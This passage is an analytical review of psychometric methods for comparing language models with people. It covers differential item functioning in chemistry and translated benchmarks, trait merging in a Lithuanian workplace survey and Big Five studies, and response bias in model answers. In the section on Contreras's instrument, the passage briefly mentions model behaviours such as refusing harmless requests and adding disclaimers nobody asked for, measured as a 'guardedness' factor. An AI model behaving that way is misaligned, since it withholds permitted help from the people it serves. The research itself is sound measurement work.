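R is the rest score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The researcher fits one version with only R, a second that adds G, and a third that also adds the product of R and G. If adding G improves the fit significantly, one group does better than the other at the same ability, which is uniform DIF. If adding the product improves the fit further, the size or direction of the gap depends on ability, which is non-uniform DIF.

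With the lower ability level coded as 0 and the higher as 1, the example gives β₂ = −0.98, which is minus the logarithm of 2.67. Adding G improves the fit by a chi-square of 19.3, well above the critical value of 3.84. Adding the product does not improve the fit further, because the odds ratio is 2.67 at both levels.

The two methods can disagree about non-uniform DIF. Suppose the two groups exchanged results at the higher level, so that 60 students and 80 models answered correctly there, while the lower level stayed as it was. The numerator and denominator of the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would both be 22, so the ratio would be 1 and the item would appear to have no DIF. Yet students would lead models by 20 points at the lower level and trail them by 20 at the higher level. The logistic regression would detect this difference through a β₃ of 1.96.

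The third method comes from item response theory, a family of models for the probability that a respondent with ability θ answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of success. The discrimination a is how sharply the probability of success rises with ability, and it corresponds to a loading in a factor model. Some versions fix a at one value for all items, and others add a guessing parameter for multiple-choice tests, where even the weakest respondent gets some answers right. A difference in b between groups is uniform DIF, and a difference in a is non-uniform DIF. When a is fixed at 1, the difference in b is the logarithm of the odds ratio at any given ability, so the item in the example is 0.98 logits (log-odds units) harder for models than for students.

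The formula contains only the gap between ability and difficulty, so if every item becomes one logit harder for a group, the data look the same as if the group had become one logit less able. To fix the scale, the researcher has to pick some anchor items, assume they are equally difficult for both groups, and measure the shifts of the remaining items against them. It is difficult to choose anchors without already knowing which items have DIF. Even with perfect anchors, DIF is relative to the rest of the test, so a weakness that affects every item equally counts as low ability.

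### Why matched respondents can still differ

These calculations don't explain why the models do worse than equally able students. The leading explanation, which also underlies the unwanted trait ζ in the opening section, is that the item draws on a second ability besides the one the test is meant to measure. Shealy and Stout (1993) built a DIF test on this idea in *A Model-Based Standardization Approach that Separates True Bias/DIF from Group Ability Differences*. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, specify that for DIF to occur, the groups must differ on the second ability among respondents who match on the intended one.

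The worked example can be rebuilt from such a second ability. Suppose the item includes a diagram. At each level of science ability, 80 of the 100 students can read diagrams of this kind but only 40 of the 100 models can. Students and models with the same two abilities have the same chance of success:

| | Can read the diagram | Cannot read the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Lower science ability | 50% | 0% |
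| Higher science ability | 90% | 40% |

At the higher level, 72 of the 80 students who can read the diagram answer correctly, as do 8 of the 20 who can't, for a total of 80. Among the models, 36 of the 40 that can read it answer correctly, as do 24 of the 60 that can't, for a total of 60. At the lower level, the same arithmetic gives 40 students and 20 models. These totals are the numbers in the first table. If the researcher also matched respondents on diagram reading, the DIF would disappear, because students and models at the same level with the same diagram-reading ability have identical success rates. Ackerman and Ma recommend matching on all the abilities that an item requires.

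Differential item functioning (DIF) can help detect conflation. Suppose a language model rates employees on several aspects of helpfulness, and its rating for "shares information with colleagues" also depends on how diligent the employee seems. Two groups of employees who are equally helpful but differ in diligence will get different ratings on that item. A DIF analysis would flag the item, showing that the rating depends on something besides helpfulness.

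The analysis would miss the problem if the two groups were equally diligent, or if the model confused the two traits completely. When every helpfulness item draws on diligence to the same degree, the total score measures a blend of both traits. Employees with the same total then match on the blend, and no item stands out. DIF analysis is therefore best at finding a few contaminated items in an otherwise sound scale. To detect complete confusion, researchers can match employees on an outside measure, such as helpfulness ratings from people who know them, instead of on the model's own total.

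Comparing humans with machines adds a further complication. Ackerman and Ma show that DIF can arise even between groups with identical distributions of both abilities, if the groups solve the problem in different ways. A student might solve a geometry item by drawing it, and a language model by algebra. The item then makes different demands on each group, even though neither lacks an ability the other has.

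A flag also doesn't identify the second ability. Any trait that 80% of the students and 40% of the models have would produce the same figures, whether it was diagram reading, familiarity with the topic or practice with the answer format. Ackerman and Ma regard finding the cause as the real challenge, and they end their article with four items from a standardised test and ask readers to guess which group each one favoured.

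The test may be meant to measure the second ability too. Shealy and Stout distinguish DIF from bias, and Maeda and Lu offer evidence for why that matters. They trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 English and mathematics items for American schools, then looked for the words that drove the predictions. Many of those words reflected minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. For example, a mathematics test that covers geometry will show DIF on its geometry items if one group is better at geometry than at the rest of mathematics. Maeda and Lu suggest that this may be why expert reviews of flagged items are so often inconclusive. The wording explained only 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on which groups they compared.

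As a baseline, only about 6% of the items in their data had a gender difference large enough to reach the size threshold for class B. The item writers followed guidelines for avoiding bias, so a low figure is expected. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of the Mantel-Haenszel method, warns that when about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be false positives. Comparisons that involve language models produce far more flags.

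### Chatbots and chemistry students

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science used human test-takers as the reference group and chatbots as the focal group in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. The human answers came from 931 high school students who took a 22-item multiple-choice chemistry test and over 4,800 people who took the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. The six chatbots were an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The researchers attached each test as a PDF, asked for a list of final answers, and repeated this 20 times per chatbot, which gave 120 rows of answers.

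They flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items with the Mantel-Haenszel method, but only 10 in each test with logistic regression. Part of the gap comes from the rule for logistic regression, which required a minimum gain in fit as well as a significant result. The measure of fit was McFadden's R², the proportional improvement in log-likelihood over a model without predictors, and the gain had to be at least 0.035. The invented science item above has a gain of 0.0349, so the logistic regression rule would not flag it, even though it is well within class C.

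Zeinfeld and colleagues ran a placebo test to find out how many flags might be accidental. For each of the two tests, they built 50 datasets in which random samples of humans took the place of the chatbots. Any flag in these datasets is a false positive, because both groups come from the same population. The Mantel-Haenszel method produced scattered false positives, at rates up to 10% for some items. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it was generally stable, but three items had false positive rates above 10%. Success on those items was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.11. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression and leaving out items whose correlation with the rest score is below 0.2.

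False positive rates of 10% or less cannot explain flags on three-quarters of the items, so real differences between humans and chatbots are probably common in both tests. However, the significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because the chatbot rows are repeated runs of six systems and so are not independent, whereas the placebo samples consisted of separate people.

Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but the two methods disagreed on every one about whether chatbots had an advantage or a disadvantage relative to equally able humans. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat this disagreement as a reason to run the placebo test, but they also present some of the Mantel-Haenszel results as cases where matching overturns the raw averages.

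Matching can do that, as the invented example showed, but only when the groups differ considerably in ability. Students averaged 71% on the chemistry test and chatbots 76%, yet all 17 Mantel-Haenszel labels for chemistry contradict the raw proportions. For example, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs got item 6 right, but it is labeled as favoring the chatbots. Item 17, which 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs got right, is labeled as favoring the students. Logistic regression matched respondents on the same rest score and agreed with the raw proportions on all ten of its chemistry items.

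The most likely explanation is a sign reversal, perhaps because the software treated the students as the focal group. The placebo test could not have revealed a reversal because it counted flags regardless of direction. A reversal would not change which items the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged, and it does not affect the next stage of the study, which used only the logistic regression labels.

Two chemistry experts reviewed the items that logistic regression had flagged and linked the chatbots' advantages to formal rules and clear concepts. Item 12 tests a common misconception, that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions. 56% of students answered it correctly, compared with about 86% of chatbot runs. The item shows DIF because many students conflate atoms with ions and the chatbots mostly do not.

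The items that put the chatbots at a disadvantage included two with partial diagrams of particles in solution and two that required careful reading and a chain of calculations. Diagram reading is a plausible second ability, since the chatbots had to interpret the figures from a PDF. The explanation about chains of calculation is less convincing, because the chatbots did far better than the students (92% against 43%) on item 16, which also involves a series of steps in which a solution's concentration changes several times. The experts knew the direction of each flag before they began, and they did not review any unflagged items for comparison. Their explanations are best treated as hypotheses to test with new items, such as the same question with the diagram described in words.

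Neither method flagged item 20, although it had the third-largest raw gap in the chemistry test. Every chatbot run answered it correctly, compared with 55% of students. When the focal group, here the chatbot runs, makes no mistakes, the odds ratio is zero and its logarithm is infinite. Neither method can then produce a finite estimate, which may be why both missed the item. This is rare with human groups, but repeated runs of a good model often agree completely, so the analysis can leave out the items where the groups differ most.

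Because the analysis matches on the rest score, a chatbot that outperformed students equally on every item would have a higher total but no DIF on any item. A flag therefore marks an item on which chatbots do unusually well or badly given their overall score. The newer chatbots scored much higher than the older ones, so the pooled scores have two separate peaks, and a single flag may describe one generation better than the other. Zeinfeld and colleagues add that the newer chatbots may have been trained on some of the questions. An item that a chatbot has memorised will look like one that suits its abilities.

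### The same questions in eleven languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* uses the same models as respondents in both groups, comparing about 100 models' answers to questions in English with their answers to translations of those questions. In school mathematics, 48.3% of items showed DIF on average. The study also tested six languages besides English on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to the humanities, and found DIF in 31.8% of those items.

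The analysis used item response theory with difficulty as the only item parameter. For the mathematics problems, it used the 63 items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages as anchors and tested the other 187. Relative to the anchors, the average item's difficulty shifted by 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in MMLU, both more than the 0.98 logits of the class C item in the worked example. Across the two benchmarks, these shifts correspond to an average change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, and 38 points among the flagged items.

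The MMLU average hides an uneven pattern:

| Language | MMLU items with DIF against English |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% |
| French | 22.4% |
| German | 25.3% |
| Chinese | 26.1% |
| Japanese | 26.6% |
| Swahili | 69.1% |

Without Swahili, the average falls from 31.8% to 24.3%. Chinese and Japanese differ from English barely more than German does, even though they are unrelated to English.

The opening section named two possible causes of DIF, clumsy translation and weak language skill, and neither is conflation. If a translation makes a question ambiguous or gives away the answer, the DIF comes from the item, not the models' concepts. Weak language skill can produce DIF even though the anchors remove any loss that all items share, because long or unusual wording will lower performance on an item more than on the anchors. A third possible cause is conflation, where a model's concepts depend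 on the language. For example, it might separate two legal or medical terms in English but treat their Swahili equivalents as synonyms.

The study proposes re-translating or removing the flagged items, which implies that translation is the problem, but it did not test this remedy. Poor language skill could explain the jump for Swahili at least as well. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and small models tend to be weakest in languages that are rare in their training data. The Swahili translations may also be worse.

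The share of items with DIF was highest in science, technology and mathematics (45.1%) and lowest in the humanities (23.5%), which counts against the popular idea that DIF comes mainly from culturally specific content. The same study found that the ranking of items by difficulty was more consistent across languages in scientific subjects than in others. Both can be true if scientific items differ widely in difficulty, because an item's difficulty can then change a lot without changing its rank. The study's advice that scientific questions transfer more reliably applies to rankings, not to the difficulty of individual items.

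The discrimination parameter may be more informative than difficulty for detecting conflation. A translated item can become harder and still measure the same ability, but if it stops separating strong models from weak ones, it may have begun to measure something else. In the study's statistical models that allow discrimination to vary, discrimination estimates for the mathematics problems correlated at only about 0.10 between pairs of languages, compared with 0.48 for difficulty. Estimation error explains only part of this low correlation, because discrimination estimates from two random halves of the model pool correlated at about 0.61 within a language.

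So most of the items that best distinguish good models from bad ones in English are not the items that do so in other languages. A DIF test on discrimination was not possible because the study had no set of items with stable discrimination to serve as anchors, so its figures of 48.3% and 31.8% cover only differences in difficulty.

Human answers could help separate the explanations. If Swahili-speaking pupils also found a flagged problem harder than English-speaking pupils of the same mathematical ability did, the translation would be the likely cause. If they did not, the cause would lie in the models, and a researcher could ask them to translate or paraphrase the problem before solving it. A model that paraphrases a problem correctly but still solves it incorrectly has probably understood the language. The published flags describe about 100 models as a group, and an item can be harder in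 Swahili for most of them without being harder for every one. To study a single model, the researcher would therefore need many answers from it, for example to several versions of each problem.

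## Do language models merge traits that people keep apart?

The strongest evidence that language models merge traits comes from Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey of Lithuanian employees, because the models and the employees answered the same items. Studies of personality questionnaires have more mixed results, and most of them don't directly compare models with people on the same items.

### The Lithuanian survey

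Šarkauskaitė surveyed the employees in the spring of 2020 for a master's thesis. The survey combined four questionnaires, on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change and engagement with change. Each has three scales, such as vigour, dedication and absorption for work engagement. Each questionnaire therefore has three pairs of scales that ought to be distinguishable, which makes 12 pairs in total.

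Each of the 37 models role-played the same 100 employees. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave the model an employee's profile, including the employee's ratings of how much was changing at work and how personally relevant the changes were. They then presented all 68 items in a single prompt, in Lithuanian and without scale names. Each model answered once per employee, so it contributed about 100 rows of data.

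The scales overlapped considerably in the employees' answers. Four of the 12 pairs had an HTMT above 0.85, and the highest was 0.95. Judging the models only by the traits the questionnaires were designed to separate would therefore fault them for overlaps that people show too.

Traits overlapped more in most models' answers than in the employees'. On average, the ratio exceeded 0.85 for 7.7 of the 11.4 pairs where it could be calculated. Some ratios couldn't be calculated because a model gave the same answer to an item for every persona, which left that item with no correlation to any other. Mistral Large 3 and a version of Grok 4.1 exceeded the threshold on 11 of 12 pairs, Claude Fable 5 on 8 of 10, and GPT-5.5 on 6 of 10. Only Qwen 3.5 397B matched the employees' 4 of 12.

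A count of pairs above a threshold is a crude measure, since a rise from 0.84 to 0.86 counts as much as a rise from 0.40 to 1. In addition, 22 of the 37 models had at least one pair with a ratio above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, so unequal loadings probably inflated some of the ratios. Estimates of the factor correlation φ for each pair, with intervals for the difference between employees and model, would be more informative, but the three-factor models did not converge reliably with so few rows. For the same reason, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had to drop their planned CFI test of invariance.

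### How far the merging goes

The bifactor analysis gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Averaged over the models, the general factor's share of the explained variance was 0.08 to 0.12 higher than among the employees, depending on the questionnaire. The difference was largest for work performance, where the employees' scales were the most distinct. The share there was 0.45 for the employees and 0.58 for the models. For attitudes to change, it was 0.67 for the employees and 0.76 for the models.

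These shifts are moderate. Even after the rise, one general factor dominated the models' answers about work performance less than it dominated the employees' answers about change. Every model also kept the broad order of the correlations, which were strongest between items within a scale, weaker between scales of the same questionnaire, and weakest between questionnaires.

The overlap also extends across questionnaires. Among the employees, positive attitudes to change go with higher engagement, which goes with better self-rated performance. An employee whose attitudes are one standard deviation more positive is expected to rate their performance 0.16 standard deviations higher through this link with engagement. In the median model's answers, this indirect effect was 0.42. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also examined seven such chains that had no detectable effect among the employees, and the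 models' pooled answers showed a clear effect in four of them. A researcher who replaced survey participants with these models would therefore find connections between traits that the employees did not show.

A third analysis compared the factors themselves. It used Tucker's congruence coefficient and a permutation test with 500 shuffles of the item labels:

| Questionnaire | Average congruence with employees | Average after shuffling | Models better than chance |
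|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

For the seven models that failed on work performance, the factor analysis found no solution. On the other questionnaires, many models had respectable coefficients, but shuffled labels could produce coefficients just as high. For instance, Nemotron 3 Super reached 0.856 on work engagement, which is a fair match by conventional rules but within the range of chance.

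Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. That can't be the main reason, because the work performance questionnaire has 18 items and three factors but a chance level of only 0.37. A more likely explanation is the strong general factor in the employees' answers to the other three questionnaires, because shuffling the labels changes little when one broad factor dominates. A model that fails the permutation test may have merged scales that the employees separate, or it may have reproduced a strong overlap already present in the employees' answers. The test shows that high congruence is poor evidence of success on these questionnaires, but it doesn't show that the models failed.

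The models were clearly good at identifying which work performance items belong together, but the general factor's share also rose the most for work performance. These findings are compatible because a model can sort items correctly into task performance and helping others while portraying almost everyone who is good at one as good at the other.

### What the profiles contribute

When a model answers the whole survey in a single prompt, its earlier answers are in its context as it generates later ones. This makes it hard to separate Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's two hypotheses, that the model answers from a general impression of the persona and that it tends to repeat the same number. Five models also answered the survey in several smaller prompts, and their answers shifted noticeably. But the HTMT, bifactor and congruence results all come from the single-prompt version, so it is unknown whether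 splitting the survey reduces the overlap between traits.

The profiles suggest another explanation. A forecaster who knows only whether each employee is a manager would predict the managers' average answer for every manager and the other employees' average for everyone else. Each item would then take only two values, so every item would correlate perfectly with every other, and HTMT would be 1 for all pairs of scales. The forecaster may understand the difference between diligence and helpfulness but doesn't know who is diligent and who is helpful.

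The models were in a similar position, because their answers could differ only through the 11 facts in the profile and random variation, whereas real employees' answers reflect everything about them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė followed one item, "I don't like changes", through a separate run in which 31 models played 30 employees 20 times each. The answers for a given persona hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. A persona's average answer was almost unrelated to the real employee's answer (a correlation of 0.05) but closely related to the profile's rating of how personally relevant the changes were (−0.72, compared with −0.14 among the employees). The models tended to portray employees who found the changes less relevant as disliking change more.

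If the same few facts drive the answers to several scales, those scales will overlap more than they do in people. This part of the overlap comes from thin profiles and the stereotypes that fill the gaps. Both can do harm in practice, but neither is the same as failing to tell two concepts apart. One could measure this part by statistically forecasting each employee's answers from the same profile and calculating HTMT for the forecasts. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė already built simple forecasts like these for their other comparisons. If the scales overlapped as much in the forecasts as in the models' answers, the profiles could account for nearly all of the overlap without any confusion of concepts.

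### Personality tests and the Big Five

Psychologists commonly describe personality using five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Researchers began giving Big Five questionnaires to language models well before the Lithuanian study. In 2023, two teams reached opposite conclusions about whether the answers are meaningful.

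*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) reported the favourable result. The study later grew to cover 18 models. Each model answered two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, under 1,250 combinations of a short biography, an instruction and an answer format. Every item had its own prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The team then built a multitrait-multimethod matrix, with the two questionnaires as the methods. To pass, a model's scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate more strongly than its scores for different traits, by an average of at least 0.40.

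GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and three versions of Google's Flan-PaLM passed. In the largest Flan-PaLM, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.90 and the margin was 0.51, so different traits correlated at about 0.39 on average. GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.84 and a margin of 0.28, so its different traits correlated at about 0.56. Dividing the correlation between traits by the correlation within them, much as HTMT does, gives 0.43 for the largest Flan-PaLM and 0.67 for GPT-3.5. Both are well below 0.85, although an average over all pairs of traits could be low even if one pair had merged. Models not trained to follow instructions had correlations near zero even for the same trait, so their scores didn't measure anything consistently.

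This is decent evidence that some models keep the five traits apart, but it has two weaknesses. Both questionnaires ask the model to rate statements about itself, so they are hardly different methods, and a habit such as agreeing with everything would affect both. The margin of 0.40 is also fixed, so a model can reach it even if its traits overlap more than they do in people.

In a more direct test, the same team wrote prompts that used 104 adjectives, such as "lazy" and "hardworking", to set a trait at one of nine levels. In one 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM, openness scores stayed near the midpoint of the scale when the prompt changed any of the other four traits. Conscientiousness and neuroticism scores shifted more, but still much less than scores for the targeted trait. In a second experiment, the prompts set all five traits high or low at once, in 32 combinations, and the larger models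 generally followed the prompts.

A model can portray someone who is hardworking and unkind if the prompt asks for it. The prompts came close to dictating the answers, since a persona described as "extremely hardworking" will agree with an item about working hard, but the results still show that the larger models can represent the traits separately. The Lithuanian results concern what models infer when the prompt doesn't specify how diligent or helpful a person is. An employer who uses a model to fill gaps in an applicant's record would need to worry about those inferences, even if the model can define both words correctly.

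### When the human factor model doesn't fit

Sühr and colleagues found that the factor model psychologists use for people fit language models' answers poorly. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each complete a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as 100 personas, either with every item in a new conversation or with all items in one. They then fitted the factor model, which has five factors and assigns each item to the trait it is meant to measure. The comparative fit index for the language models' answers was between 0.24 and 0.58, below the minimum of 0.95 in the standard they applied.

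The poor fit stopped the analysis before any test of invariance, because comparing loadings and intercepts makes sense only if the factor model describes each group reasonably well. Sühr and colleagues also warn that ordinary reliability statistics would have hidden the problem. GPT-4's answers had a reliability of 0.90 or more, which would normally be considered excellent.

These figures make the comparison with people look clearer than it is. The same kind of five-factor model had a fit of only 0.71 for human answers to a similar questionnaire. A more elaborate model, with three subscales per trait and an extra factor for the tendency to agree, fits human answers about acceptably but failed to converge when fitted to the language models' answers. However, 100 rows is a small sample for a 60-item questionnaire, and small samples make both poor fit and failed estimation more likely.

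Poor fit also doesn't show that traits have merged, because a five-factor model fits badly both when all the answers follow one factor and when they are scattered almost at random. GPT-3.5's answers formed no clear clusters, which looks more like scatter. The result closest to a merger came from Llama 2, where the items formed two clusters instead of five when the researchers used no personas and varied only the answer to the first item.

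Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, found a much clearer merger in a larger sample. They first assessed five Big Five questionnaires and concluded that the items had to be adapted to suit language models. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92.

The respondents in this study were different models, as in the benchmark comparison by Desai and colleagues, so the traits could correlate strongly even if every model can tell them apart. A comparison by Zierahn and colleagues of base models with versions trained to follow instructions suggests that this training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. If it affects some models more than others, those models will score as more agreeable, more conscientious and less anxious at once. Only 3% of the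 variance in scores lay between models, so the correlation of 0.92 describes a small part of the variation in the answers, and it is better evidence of what developers train for than of any model's concepts.

### Should researchers stop giving models human tests?

Many of these researchers conclude that human questionnaires are the wrong tool. In their position paper, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that human tests are calibrated on people, so researchers should develop tests specific to AI instead. Zierahn and colleagues likewise want evaluations designed for language models. They worry that regulators and developers may rely on scores that don't measure what their names suggest.

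Serapio-García takes the more permissive position that researchers may use a human test if they validate it for the model in question. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, he describes the team's method as a framework for validating an AI evaluation and testing how well it predicts real-world behaviour. On this view, a failed validation is evidence only against using that test on that model, and the earlier results for GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM still stand.

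It is fair to judge tests by how well they predict behaviour, and human tests have mostly done badly at predicting how models behave. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores were moderately reliable when the researchers varied the items and prompts, but they did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. In some cases the correlation was negative, so a model that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire could behave in a more prejudiced way. Serapio-García and colleagues did find a link between traits and behaviour when they asked models to write social media posts, but the same prompt set the personality for both the questionnaire and the posts.

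Human traits may not be the right ones for describing models. Several teams have failed to find the human factor structure in models' answers, including Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) in *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, points out that such tests leave two possibilities open. Models' descriptions of themselves may be uninformative, or traits such as extraversion may not be the ways in which models differ.

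To find out, Contreras wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A factor analysis of 240 of the items produced five factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were nearly identical in the first and second halves of the runs, with congruence coefficients of at least 0.957, and they mostly remained when any one developer's models were excluded.

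But this instrument would also fail by the standard that Sühr and colleagues used. A strict confirmatory model had a comparative fit index of only 0.53, about the same as GPT-4's on the human questionnaire. Contreras notes that poor fit is typical of broad personality-style factors and relies on replication instead. That seems reasonable, but the same reasoning applies to human questionnaires, so poor fit alone is a weak argument for replacing them.

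Contreras then compared the scores with the models' behaviour. The models responded to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same five traits. The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average across the traits, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 on average with independent ratings by AI judges, so they were not just noise.

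The failure was most striking for guardedness, where people agreed with each other most but the models' own scores correlated with people's ratings at −0.14. Verbosity scores came closest to matching people's ratings (0.40), but with only 25 models the interval includes zero, and the scores didn't predict how many words a model wrote. For responsiveness, the models' scores correlated much more strongly with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), so a developer who validated the questionnaire only with AI judges might wrongly conclude that it works.

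Replacing human traits with AI-specific ones therefore did not solve the problem of prediction, and Contreras does not claim that it would. The question format may be part of the reason. Contreras also wrote items that describe a situation and offer four possible actions. For the same kinds of behaviour, these items and the ordinary ones produced unrelated rankings of the models, with an average correlation of −0.07. Campbell and Fiske would have expected two methods of measuring one trait to agree much better.

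Human tests still have an advantage for studying conflation, because people's answers to the same items can serve as the reference. Using the tests this way doesn't require assuming that the model has a personality. An instrument built from models' own answers has no such reference. Contreras began with 12 kinds of behaviour and ended with five factors, one of which draws on 11 of the 12. The models may be confusing those behaviours when they describe themselves, or the behaviours may really occur together. Human ratings of all 12 behaviours in the models' actual responses could help settle this, because they would show which ones occur together.

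## Is the merging a confusion of concepts or a habit of answering?

Scales can overlap in a model's answers even if the model doesn't confuse the concepts they measure. This happens when it chooses high numbers for some personas and low numbers for others, whatever the statement. Psychometricians call this a response bias. It is the strongest rival explanation for Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's finding that 67% of scale pairs were too close to count as distinct.

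Researchers can detect response bias with reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates a low level of the trait. For the trait "hardworking", "I finish my tasks on time" is a forward-keyed item, and "I often leave work unfinished" would be a reverse-keyed one. A hardworking respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who agrees with both is probably answering out of habit. The work performance questionnaire in the Lithuanian survey has no reverse-keyed items, so researchers can't tell these respondents apart within a scale.

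### Separating the trait from the habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express the idea as an equation for one answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is noise. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, but the bias b moves them in the same direction, so b is not multiplied by k. On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 has an expected answer of 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 to forward-keyed items and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 to reverse-keyed ones.

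Averaging over many items removes most of the noise, which leaves

- forward average = θ + b
- reverse average = 2m − θ + b

Half the difference between the two averages is the trait's distance from the midpoint, which is 1 here. The bias is the amount by which the mean of the two averages exceeds the midpoint, here 0.5.

The same two averages show what makes respondents differ from each other. The bias enters both with a plus sign, and the trait enters them with opposite signs, so their covariance across respondents is

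σ²_b − σ²_θ

or the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If the correlation between the averages is negative, respondents differ mainly in the trait. If it is positive, they differ mainly in bias. When trait and bias are independent, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variance.

### What 56 models and 20,993 people answered

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with a roughly equal number of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and compared them with 20,993 people who had answered the same items. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a fresh conversation. The ranges cover the five traits:

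| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between forward and reverse averages | −0.69 to −0.82 | +0.61 to +0.81 |
| Bias as a share of systematic variance | 9% to 16% | 81% to 90% |

People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, but models that agreed more with one statement also tended to agree more with the other. The correlations remained between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, which models sometimes misread, made almost no difference either.

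The bias share is a ratio, so it can be high because bias varies a lot or because traits vary little. Both seem true here, since the models' estimated trait levels clustered near the midpoint of the scale. A share of 85% therefore doesn't mean 85% of any one answer is bias.

The study also covered 24 questionnaires and choice tasks measuring risk preference, for a total of 29 instruments. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and reliability reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero. Across all 29, instruments with a larger share of reverse-keyed items tended to have lower average correlations between items, and this relationship had a correlation of −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. High reliability in a model's answers may therefore reflect the questionnaire's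 wording more than the model itself.

Greater capability reduces the bias, but not reliably. Among the open models, size was only weakly related to bias (correlations of −0.14 to −0.25, none significant). The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

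These results provide much weaker evidence about the most capable models than about small ones. The panel had 46 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, with a median of about 7.5 billion, and only ten proprietary models. The proprietary models' forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but more weakly, and ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

The bias share also doesn't carry over to studies in which one model plays many personas. A model that always answers half a point too high adds the same amount to every row, which doesn't change any correlations. Bias can make scales overlap only if it varies between personas. The single-prompt format of the Lithuanian survey made this kind of bias possible. The 56-model study makes it a plausible explanation, but it didn't measure bias between personas.

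The Lithuanian survey provides little direct evidence. The models reproduced people's answers slightly less well on reverse-keyed items than on forward-keyed ones. A habit of answering would explain this, but so would misreading. Telling the models to avoid biased answering did not eliminate the difference between their answers and people's.

The existing answers may allow a better check, because one of the work performance scales covers counterproductive behaviour, where a high score is bad. A habit of choosing high numbers would raise that scale's correlation with task performance, while a general impression of a good worker would lower it. Comparing this correlation between the models' and the employees' answers would help separate the two explanations.

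### How much overlap can bias create?

Meyer and colleagues' equation also implies how response bias affects HTMT, the ratio of correlations between scales to correlations within them. What follows is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Take two scales with only forward-keyed items, measuring two unrelated traits of equal variance, and let the same bias affect both. The covariances between items are then

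- same scale: σ²_θ + σ²_b
- different scales: σ²_b

Two items from different scales share nothing but the bias. Dividing by the total variance of an item turns these covariances into correlations, and that variance cancels in the ratio:

HTMT = σ²_b / (σ²_θ + σ²_b)

The right-hand side is the share of systematic variance that comes from bias. When that share is 0.85, HTMT reaches the usual threshold even though the traits are unrelated and the respondent does not confuse them.

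If the traits correlate at φ, bias needs to do less. With π as the bias share, the ratio becomes

HTMT = π + (1 − π)φ

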